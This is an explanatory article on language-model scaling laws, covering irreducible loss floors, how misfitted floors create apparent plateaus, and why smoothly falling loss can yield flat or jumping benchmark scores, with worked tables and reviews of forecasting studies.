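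The remark is wrong for excess loss, at least if the formula holds. Excess loss follows a power law with an exponent three times the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for total loss. It also better measures a model's own error. As Liu explains, total loss is the text's entropy plus a term for how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities, and only the second term is due to the model. Ord measures accuracy as the reciprocal of total loss, so even a perfect predictor would score only 0.59. His worry about cost still applies in a different form, since each tenfold increase in compute brings a gain 30% smaller than the last in the table, compared with 11% smaller in the earlier example without a floor.

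But the floor may not explain the whole bend. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw curvature in how the best model size grows with compute. The floor can't cause that curvature in their formula, which makes the best size an exact power law of compute whatever the floor's value. They left explaining it to later work.

### Why two different laws fit the same range

A curve with an exponent of 0.155 has a slope of 0.05 on a chart of total loss when about a third of that loss is above the floor. With Hoffmann's constants, this happens at 2.5 nats, or about 1.5 × 10^20 operations. Near that point, the curve looks much the same as a straight line with a slope of 0.05 and no floor.

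The forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* made this comparison in 2022, two months after the Chinchilla paper. The table below repeats it with the unrounded constants and adds the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues:

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | Hoffmann and colleagues, floor 1.69 | Besiroglu and colleagues, floor 1.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.96 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
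| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 2.14 |
| 10^23 | 1.87 | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 10^25 | 1.48 | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.88 |

From 10^19 to 10^22 operations, the 2020 law and the Chinchilla law never differ by more than 0.09 nats. Above about 7 × 10^23, the 2020 law predicts a loss below the Chinchilla floor, and by 10^26 the gap between the two laws is almost half a nat. Someone who extrapolated the 2020 line to 10^25 operations would expect a loss of 1.48. If the model reached only 1.84, they would think scaling had stopped working, even though the Chinchilla formula predicts 1.84.

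The two teams used different text and tokenized it differently, so the close agreement in the levels is partly luck. The laws also diverge at low compute, giving 4.18 and 5.27 nats at 10^16 operations, so measurements over a wide enough range can in principle tell such curves apart. The difference in shape matters more. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the loss of six Pythia models against their size, with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. The paper concludes that total loss on a log-log chart should be fitted with a curve instead of the usual straight line.

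### How uncertain the floor is

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did not have the original data to check the Chinchilla fit, so they reconstructed it from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour, which is accurate to about 0.01 nats. From 240 points they estimated a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, and exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. The two exponents imply a compute exponent of 0.178.

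The original fit went wrong because the team averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained some strangely narrow confidence intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

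The two formulas have floors 0.12 nats apart. They agree to within 0.02 nats between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, the range of Hoffmann's fixed-budget experiments, but give different estimates of how much improvement is left. Chinchilla is 0.23 nats above the floor according to the original fit and 0.16 according to the new one. A model trained with 10^26 operations that reached a loss of 1.88 would be right on the new curve. The original curve reaches 1.88 at about 2 × 10^24 operations, so by that standard the model would seem to have wasted 98% of its compute.

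Better software has not fully solved the problem of estimating the floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that if the floor were known, fitting would reduce to drawing a straight line through points on log-log axes. In practice, developers must estimate the floor from the same data as the other constants. *Skaling* (2026) describes it as "only weakly identified", meaning that most runs provide little information about it and the other constants shift to make up for a wrong value. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that several sets of constants can fit equally well. When that happens, the choice of fitting program determines which set a developer extrapolates from.

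*Skaling* tries to avoid this problem by fitting the differences in loss between pairs of runs. In each pair, one run had at least as much of both resources as the other and reached a lower loss. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the floor, which the method estimates at the end from what the fitted terms leave unexplained. On two datasets, this removed most of the Chinchilla formula's extrapolation error. *Skaling* attributes much of that error to the floor, but also notes that the method gives extra weight to runs at the edges of the tested range, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from removing the floor.

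Other recent estimates are just as loose. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) fixes the floor at 1.55, and reports that 1.85 would mainly have rescaled the exponent for model size, to about 0.3. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) fits one shared floor to 28 settings from five model families and gets 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.352. (A token usually covers several bytes, so these numbers are not comparable with 1.69.)

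The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to 54 runs on C4, a collection of web pages, and its constants imply a floor of 1.87. DeepMind's floor was 1.69, but refitting the same data raised it to 1.82, so most of the gap between the two datasets may come from the fitting rather than from C4 being less predictable than DeepMind's mix of text.

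Mistakes in dividing compute between parameters and data matter much less here. Xu, Elmatad and colleagues show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that another of Hoffmann's methods, which fits a parabola to find the best model size at each budget, is biased even on noiseless synthetic data. Using data for Meta's Llama 3, they estimate that this bias wastes 6.5% of the training compute. With an exponent of 0.155, that loss of compute raises the excess loss by only about 1%, or about 0.001 nats for a model 0.10 nats above the floor.

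### A wrong floor can create or hide a plateau

Suppose an analyst has the four total losses from the worked example, unrounded, and subtracts the wrong floor before plotting them. The slopes on a log-log chart are then:

| Floor subtracted | First tenfold step | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.020 | −0.015 | −0.011 |
| 1.60 (too low) | −0.114 | −0.102 | −0.089 |
| 1.69 (correct) | −0.155 | −0.155 | −0.155 |
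| 1.75 (too high) | −0.204 | −0.237 | −0.307 |

Setting the floor too low makes steady progress look like it is slowing down, and setting it too high makes the same progress look like it is speeding up. Leaving the floor out is the extreme case of setting it too low.

Forecasts go wrong in the same direction. A curve with a floor of 1.60, fitted to the first two models, predicts a loss of 1.778 for the fourth. The actual loss is 1.793, so a model that followed the true law seems to have fallen short by 0.015 nats. With a floor of 1.75, the forecast is 1.809. If the model did reach only 1.809, it would seem to be on schedule, and the analyst would miss a real departure from the true law, which reaches that loss with about 40% of the compute.

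*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* observes that the floor should not exceed the lowest loss any model has already reached on the same text. This partly guards against setting the floor too high, but in the example it would rule out 1.75 only after compute had grown about 30,000-fold. Setting the floor too low is the error that produces false plateaus, and the only limit on that side is that the floor can't be negative. So an analyst who claims that the excess loss has stopped following a power law should show that the bend appears with every floor the data allow.

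### The three regimes

Zhao and Ren took their picture of a power law between two flat stretches from a sketch by Hestness and colleagues (2017), which follows the error as training data grow. The Chinchilla formula gets the first flat stretch wrong, since its data term grows without limit as the data run out. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 possible tokens would have a loss of 10.4 nats, and a sensible model should never do much worse than that. Bryant (2026) proposes a replacement,

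$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h},$$

where L₀ is the loss of an uninformed guess and h adds up the penalties for a model that is too small, trains too briefly or overfits its data. When h is large, the loss levels off at L₀. When h is small, the loss is close to E plus a multiple of h, which brings back the Chinchilla form if data are plentiful.

The power law therefore fails at the beginning, but it need not fail at the other end. A power law with a floor under it already includes the final flattening, and the excess loss can keep falling along the same straight line. The final regime has no sharp starting point. If it begins when the log-log slope of the total loss has dropped to half its full value, which happens when the excess loss equals the floor, the Chinchilla formula puts the start at about 10^18 operations, roughly one three-thousandth of what GPT-2 used.

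## Why smoothly falling loss can give a flat score

Public claims about AI progress mostly rest on *downstream scores*, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right or the share of its programs that work. These scores depend on the model's probabilities, as the loss does, but through a different formula. The *loss-to-score curve*, which relates the two, is usually flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Where it is flat, the loss can keep falling exactly as the scaling law predicts while the score hardly moves.

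### From probabilities to a score

Suppose a question has a single right answer that is 20 tokens long, such as a line of code. The model gives each token of that answer a probability, based on the question and the tokens before it. The loss on the answer is the average negative log probability of its 20 tokens. An exact-match rule awards one point if all 20 tokens are right and nothing otherwise. If the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, its chance of earning the point is the product of the 20 probabilities, or p^20 when they all equal p.

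| Probability of each right token | Loss on the answer (nats per token) | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.892 | 0.000002% | |
| 0.64 | 0.446 | 0.013% | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1.2% | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12.2% | 11.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 35.8% | 23.7 |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 66.8% | 30.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 81.8% | 15.0 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 90.5% | 8.7 |
| 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 95.1% | 4.7 |

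The loss roughly halves from each row to the next. The step from 0.41 to 0.64 brings the largest fall in loss in the table, 0.446 nats, but raises the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The four steps from 0.80 to 0.99 raise the score from about 1% to 82%. After the last row, any further halvings can add less than five points in total.

With T tokens in the answer and an average loss of L on them, the score is

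$$S = e^{-TL}, \qquad \text{and if } L = aC^{-\gamma}, \qquad S = \exp\left(-TaC^{-\gamma}\right).$$

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) identifies this curve as a Gompertz function, a lopsided S-shape, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits the same form to real test accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. On a log-x chart, the slope is γ·TL·e^(−TL), which is largest when TL equals 1 and the score is 37%. For a 20-token answer, this happens when each token has a probability of about 0.95.

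A longer answer moves this curve to the right on a log-x chart but doesn't make it steeper, because T only multiplies the constant a. Whatever the answer's length, raising the score from 10% to 90% requires a 22-fold fall in the loss on the answer. At the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, that would take over 400 million times the compute. For the rise to fit within a hundredfold increase in compute, the exponent would have to be about 0.67. So exact matching alone can't produce a sharp rise from the general scaling law. The loss on these particular answers must also fall several times faster than the average loss on all text, which is possible because the average includes much text unrelated to the question.

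Pass marks can make scores rise more steeply. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to nearly certain over a short period. *From Approximation to Emergence* models this with a hidden score that rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in scale, and a test that records only whether that score exceeds a threshold. The result on a single question then jumps from 0 to 1, while the score on a test whose questions have many different thresholds rises more gradually.

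### What makes a score flat

The most common flat stretch is at the level of guessing, which is close to 0% for written answers and 25% for questions with four options. On a log-x chart, it is a horizontal line on the left that can run across several tenfold increases in compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this line can mislead. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even with about 5 × 10^23 training operations. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a redesign, using 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

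If the score is near zero, more attempts can show whether the model is improving. A test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly give 0% for the first two rows of the table. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let the model keep answering until one or two answers pass, up to about 100,000 tries. The score is the number of passes divided by the number of tries. They found success rates around 10^-5 in small models, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

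This does not work on four-option questions, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because lucky guesses hide such small gains. For those questions, an analyst can measure the probability of the right answer instead. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes another method, giving the models hints of varying strength. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without it.

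Near the ceiling, the score is flat because few mistakes remain to remove. A rise from 90.5% to 95.1% looks like a stall on a log-x chart, though the model makes about half as many mistakes. The error rate is better to plot. When it is small, it is approximately TL, so it falls in a straight line on a log-log chart, with the same exponent as the loss on the answers. Small tests limit how far this line can be followed. With 1,000 questions, a 5% error rate means 50 mistakes, give or take about seven.

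A logarithmic error axis does nothing for the other end of the curve, where the error rate is close to 100% for every model. For exact-match tests, one transformation straightens the whole curve:

$$\ln(-\ln S) = \ln(Ta) - \gamma \ln C.$$

Hu and colleagues used this form with model size in place of compute and found an almost straight line on several tasks.

Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling on the score. If 8% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, a model that knew every answer would score only 92%. If a model's true error rate falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, its measured error rate falls from 17% to 12.5% to 10%. The score levels off below 100% on a log-x chart, and the error line bends on a log-log chart, as irreducible loss bends a chart of total loss.

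Switching to the probability of the keyed answer makes errors in the answer key a worse problem. As the model becomes more confident in the correct option, it gives less probability to the wrong one in the key, so its loss on these questions rises. Someone has to recheck the keys and recalculate the score without the mislabeled questions. A sensible place to start is with questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key.

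The score may also be flat because the model has really stopped improving at the task. The loss in a scaling law is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose it falls by 0.04 nats because the loss on computer code, a fifth of the text, has fallen by 0.20. That gives no reason to expect a higher score on a history quiz, which can go flat at 60% as easily as at 25%. An analyst can check for this by measuring the loss on the quiz's correct answers. If that loss is also flat, a finer scoring rule will not reveal hidden progress in history.

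Liu warns that two models with the same loss can have different scores. Widening a model and adding layers may lower the loss by the same amount, but the wider model may be better at recalling knowledge and the deeper one at reasoning.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

On a chart that starts in the flat part of the curve, the steep part looks like a new ability suddenly appearing. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in their paper on emergence. GPT-3's score on arithmetic problems, mostly three-digit sums, stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

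"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" suggested that scoring rules might contribute to sudden jumps in score. On six tasks where small models scored near chance, the paper found that the loss on the answers was improving all along. But it described scoring rules as an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only has to choose between labels, and the loss did not predict when a jump would come.

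*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come mainly from the scoring rule and secondarily from having too few test questions. The 20-token example uses the paper's mathematical model, which assumes that loss follows a power law and that an answer counts only if every token is right. The model implies that the jumps should disappear under a rule that gives partial credit, and that small language models should score slightly above zero if the test is large enough.

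"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether the choice of metric can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. It uses four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when answers had four or five digits. Improvement was smooth when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to get the right answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. However, four models are not many for judging smoothness, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

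For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% of the jumps came from two metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. This percentage would be more informative if the paper also gave the share of all tasks that use those two metrics.

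A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models. On tasks where their scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained one set of networks to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild images suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the reported ones, and the researchers explicitly allow that some emergence may be real.

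In his reply, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei reasonably argues that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is not much use. He also had not seen good evidence that smooth measures could predict when the exact score would rise. Some tasks showed jumps even under the smooth measures, including one that involved transliterating phonetic symbols, where the loss itself had a large kink. Smith had also complained that logarithmic axes create the effect. Wei checked this by redrawing the arithmetic chart on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

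The argument about exact answers doesn't undermine the explanation of false plateaus. A flat exact-match score may fairly describe how useful a model is without being evidence that training has stopped working. The kink in the loss is a stronger objection, because a scoring rule can't have caused it. Windows on Theory adds that reasoning often depends on many steps in a row all succeeding, and that people may not know how to break a task into those steps until they have solved it. In that case, we may be unable to predict which tasks the next model will solve, even with a perfect forecast of the loss.

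### Multiple-choice tests and the wrong options

In the 20-token example, the score depends only on the probability of the right answer, but multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose the right option's probability doubles from 0.010 to 0.020, while the strongest wrong option's rises from 0.008 to 0.025. (The numbers are small because the model also assigns probability to text that is not among the options.) The loss on the right answer falls by 0.69 nats, yet the model now gets wrong a question it used to get right.

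Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters, using five model families and twelve tests. For each question, they calculated how closely the model's result tracked training compute, and repeated this at each stage of the scoring:

1. Take the logarithm of the right option's probability among everything the model might write.
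2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options.
4. Give a point if the right option has the largest share.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage left the rankings unchanged. After the third, only about 40% were above 0.75, and the fourth lowered the correlations further. The other tests showed a similar pattern.

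Most of the damage therefore occurs before anyone applies an all-or-nothing rule. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if three wrong options have 0.2 each, but wrong if a single wrong option has the remaining 0.6. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, perhaps because better models learn what a plausible answer looks like before they learn which one is true. But even when the right option has the same probability, the probability on the wrong ones can differ by many orders of magnitude.

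Averaging over thousands of questions does not remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them is a close rival to the right answer, so the changes need not cancel out. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 result, in which the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps. A measure can make the average curve look smooth and still be a poor guide to how performance on individual questions changes with compute. The first-stage quantity is the safest measure of whether a model is still improving on a multiple-choice test.

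These results also suggest caution about *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), which reports that loss fell smoothly in two model families while MMLU accuracy stayed flat, and treats this as a ceiling on what the models can learn. The loss improved 48 times as much as the accuracy in relative terms, but any such ratio is large when accuracy barely changes, so it adds little to the finding that accuracy was flat. Models that still score at chance level would show the same pattern, and Wei and colleagues found that larger models do score above chance on MMLU.

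### Jumps that remain under finer measures

In some later experiments, switching to a continuous measure did not smooth the curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and the similar C-Eval for models saved partway through training. Accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score all began to improve only once the general training loss had fallen below a certain level. In such cases, a flat line in a continuous measure does not rule out later improvement, and progress before the threshold is visible only in the general loss.

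Hu and colleagues used repeated sampling and found that, on some tasks, small models improved steadily, but the improvement then sped up more than their formula predicted. They tested whether the need for several correct reasoning steps could explain the acceleration and concluded that it could not. They favor the hypothesis that the network contains several circuits for the same task and that better ones take over as the network grows.

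*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token, both during training and from one model size to the next. The timing of these rises was partly random and varied between runs that differed only in their starting values, so a flat score in a single training run may be due to chance. The experiments also suggest that attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens, are involved, because modifying a handful of them produced an ability before it would have arisen by itself.

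Sudden gains in particular abilities are compatible with a smooth scaling law. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Michaud and others that language consists of many separate subtasks, which networks learn one at a time. If networks learn thousands of these subtasks at different scales, the average loss can fall smoothly while the score on a test that depends on a few of them stays flat and then jumps.

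Two recent reviews, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. In one of the report's examples, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, with no increase in model size.

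## How well loss has predicted test scores

Since at least GPT-4, developers have used small models to forecast the test scores of large ones, some very accurately. Other researchers have trained pairs of models with nearly equal loss but very different scores. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured loss on different text, used different tests and compared models that differed in different ways.

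### The two-step forecast

Small models tend to score near chance on hard tests, so a line through their scores says little about a large model. The two-step method gets around this by using the loss on the test's correct answers:

1. Train a series of small models, measure their loss on the correct answers, and fit that loss against training compute.
2. Take models that range from poor to good at the test, and fit their scores against their loss on the correct answers. The developer can include older, larger models here, even if they don't lie on the first curve.

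To forecast a new model's score, the developer puts its planned compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second:

$$L_{\text{ans}}(C) = E + kC^{-\gamma}, \qquad S(C) = g\big(L_{\text{ans}}(C)\big).$$

Suppose that for a four-option test, the first step predicts a loss of L = 0.60 + 0.60(C/10^20)^−0.155 at compute C, and the second converts that loss into a score of 25 + 70/(1 + e^(12(L − 0.90))) percent. The last column shows how many points below the forecast the score would be if the loss on the answers were 0.02 nats higher than predicted.

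| Compute (FLOP) | Loss on the answers | Forecast score | Shortfall from a miss of 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.20 | 27% | 0.4 points |
| 10^21 | 1.02 | 38% | 2.4 |
| 10^22 | 0.89 | 61% | 4.2 |
| 10^23 | 0.81 | 78% | 3.3 |
| 10^24 | 0.74 | 86% | 2.1 |
| 10^25 | 0.70 | 89% | 1.4 |

An error of the same size matters about ten times as much in the middle of the curve as at the bottom. A forecast for the bottom of an S-curve, where every model scores at chance, will almost always look accurate, so it is weak evidence that the method works. In the second step, someone who had only the models in the first two rows could not tell whether the score levels off at 95% or at 80%, which is why the older, larger models are useful.

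### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a forecast of the model's performance on HumanEval, which OpenAI registered before training had finished. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and a model solves one if its program passes the tests. OpenAI fitted a power law directly to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, without first predicting loss, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The negative logarithm turns an exact-match score back into something like a loss.

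OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report's chart shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable, because the logarithm of a pass rate can't be estimated when every sample fails. But the forecast therefore did not cover the problems on which a new ability would have been most surprising.

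In 2024, Meta used the two-step method to forecast how the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The first step used small models from Meta's scaling experiments, and the second added the older Llama 2 models. The forecast extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude of compute and was slightly below the actual score.

These results are impressive, but they come from developers who controlled the data and training recipe at every model size and chose which tests to publish.

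### Averages and single tests

Two academic papers from 2024 supported this with more models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and plotted their scores on 12 tests against their loss at many points during training. On each test, the three sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained long enough to match a larger one's loss also roughly matched its score.

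Gadre and colleagues, in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used the relationship between loss and the average error rate on 17 tests to predict the average error of two larger runs from experiments that took a twentieth of the compute. They chose the 17 tests from a pool of 46 because a small model already scored well above chance on them.

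In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined all 46 tests. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction partway, were too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. They also found that apparently harmless choices, such as which text they used to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

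The 39% figure depends on which models were tested. Many were small, and a test that shows no trend below 7 billion parameters may show a clear one above that size. But a forecaster who has only the small models still can't tell on which of those tests scores will improve in larger models.

An average score can be predictable even when most of the individual scores are not, because unexpectedly high scores on some tests offset unexpectedly low scores on others. If the errors on 17 tests are independent, averaging shrinks the typical error by a factor of about four. But a forecast of the average is less useful, since a hospital can't use it to tell whether the next model will be any better at medicine.

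*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (late 2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, without predicting loss first, for models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. It finds that this extrapolates better than the two-step method, where an error in the first step carries over into the second. The 39% figure applies only to predicting scores on many different tests from loss on one body of text, so it does not show that most scores are unpredictable by any method.

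But the simplest version of the direct method assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, which developers can't keep when they run short of fresh text. The next experiment suggests that the relation between loss and scores may hold even when the relation between compute and loss changes.

### One curve for models trained alike

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied pretraining with plentiful compute but limited text. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens. They then trained many of the models on the same documents again, in some cases dozens of times, or on paraphrases written by another model.

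Their formula is the Chinchilla formula with a discount on second-hand text:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}.$$

D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, and η is the value of a repeated or paraphrased token relative to a fresh one. η falls as repetition increases, so the total benefit has a ceiling. With the fitted constants, a 600-million-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter can gain no more from endless repetition than from about four times its original text in new documents. Repetition therefore causes a real plateau in the model's loss against compute, well before the loss reaches the floor that the Chinchilla scaling law would predict for a model of that size.

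Qin and colleagues plotted two averages against models' loss on held-out documents. The first was the loss on the correct answers to hard tests such as GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and HumanEval, and the second was the accuracy on five easier tests, including HellaSwag and RACE. In both plots, models of every size and training method fell on a single curve, so the results depended on a model's loss and not on how it had reached that loss. Qin and colleagues conclude that loss on held-out text is "a sufficient statistic for downstream capability".

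That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. All the models had the same architecture and optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training), their text came from the same collection, and both plots show averages. The experiment varied how much text the models were trained on and how often it was repeated, and shows that these don't matter once the loss is known.

The results from Qin and colleagues also give an idea of how accurate the compute-to-loss step is at small scale. They fitted their formula to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with 60 to 600 million. The predictions were typically off by about 8%, which they describe as a clean transfer. In the worked example without a floor, however, an error of only 6% was equivalent to losing two thirds of the compute.

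Something similar holds after *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, for four customers of Baseten. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and whether they adjusted all the parameters or only a small add-on, producing 224 versions. Another language model graded each version's work on 200 held-out examples.

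Among versions that shared a base model and type of fine-tuning, those with lower loss tended to get better grades. The rank correlation between loss and grade was between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that ordering the versions from lowest to highest loss also ordered them from best to worst grade. The result is encouraging for anyone who selects models by loss, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The training examples were outputs that a model had revised until they passed the customer's own evaluation, so a model that imitated them closely was bound to get good grades from a grader who used the same criteria.

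Loss predicted scores poorly across the two families. The correlation across nine base models from both families was only −0.35, though it was negative within each family on every task. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but scored worse. This may be partly because the two families split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. Charts that place models from several companies on one loss axis have this problem unless they use a common unit, such as bits per byte.

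### Equal loss and different scores

Experiments that hold almost everything else fixed provide the strongest evidence that loss is not a complete guide to test scores. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same data with the same settings, changing only how the optimiser combined information from different sources.

A model can reach a given average loss over sources such as web pages, code and mathematics by being close to the best setting for every source, or by sitting at a compromise far from all of them. In a simplified case, where each source's loss is a bowl of the same steepness *a* and a new task resembles the old ones, they prove that

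$$\text{expected loss on the new task} = \text{training loss} + \frac{a\sigma^2}{K}.$$

K is the number of sources, and σ² measures how far apart the minima of their losses are. Two models with equal training loss can therefore perform differently on a new task, and the one whose minima are closer together should do better. The Nexus optimiser favours such solutions by taking small steps on successive batches of text and using the total movement as its update.

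At about 3 billion parameters, the model trained with the standard optimiser, AdamW, had a loss of 1.606 and the Nexus model had 1.602. The average score rose from 37.1% to 40.3%. The separate tests show where the difference came from:

| Test | Fall in loss on the answers | Score with AdamW | Score with Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.086 | 47.8% | 48.9% |
| GPQA | 0.024 | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.029 | 22.6% | 23.4% |
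| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.030 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| GSM8K | 0.032 | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| MATH500 | 0.028 | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| HumanEval | 0.030 | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.001 | 38.0% | 38.0% |

More than half of the total gain came from GSM8K. The maths and coding scores are all whole percentages, so the samples may have been small, and a four-point gain on HumanEval could easily be luck. The gain on GSM8K is harder to attribute to luck. Chen and colleagues report that the Nexus model still solved over 95% of the problems that the AdamW model had solved, so nearly all the changes were improvements.

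The table supports the first step of the two-step method but casts doubt on the second. The loss on the answers fell by 0.032 nats on average, eight times as much as the loss on general text, so the first step would have detected an improvement that the general-text loss missed. But falls of about 0.03 nats went with gains of 15 points on GSM8K, 8 on MATH500 and none on BBH, while the GPQA score fell. Some variation is expected because different tests have different curves, but a single curve on which scores rise as loss falls can't give a lower score for a lower loss except through noise.

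The strongest setting of Nexus that Chen and colleagues tried is an even clearer case. Its loss was 1.622, well above AdamW's 1.606, but its average score was still slightly higher, at 37.7%.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the flatness of the solution, meaning how little a model's predictions change when its parameters shift slightly, could make up for what loss misses. Across their nine base models, flatter models scored higher on tests, with a rank correlation of 0.90, much stronger than the one for loss. But larger models were also flatter, and after allowing for size the correlation fell to about 0.15. Among fine-tuned versions of one model, adding flatness to loss did not reliably improve the prediction of scores, although flatter versions seemed to retain more of their general ability to follow instructions.

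### When training continues after the loss is measured

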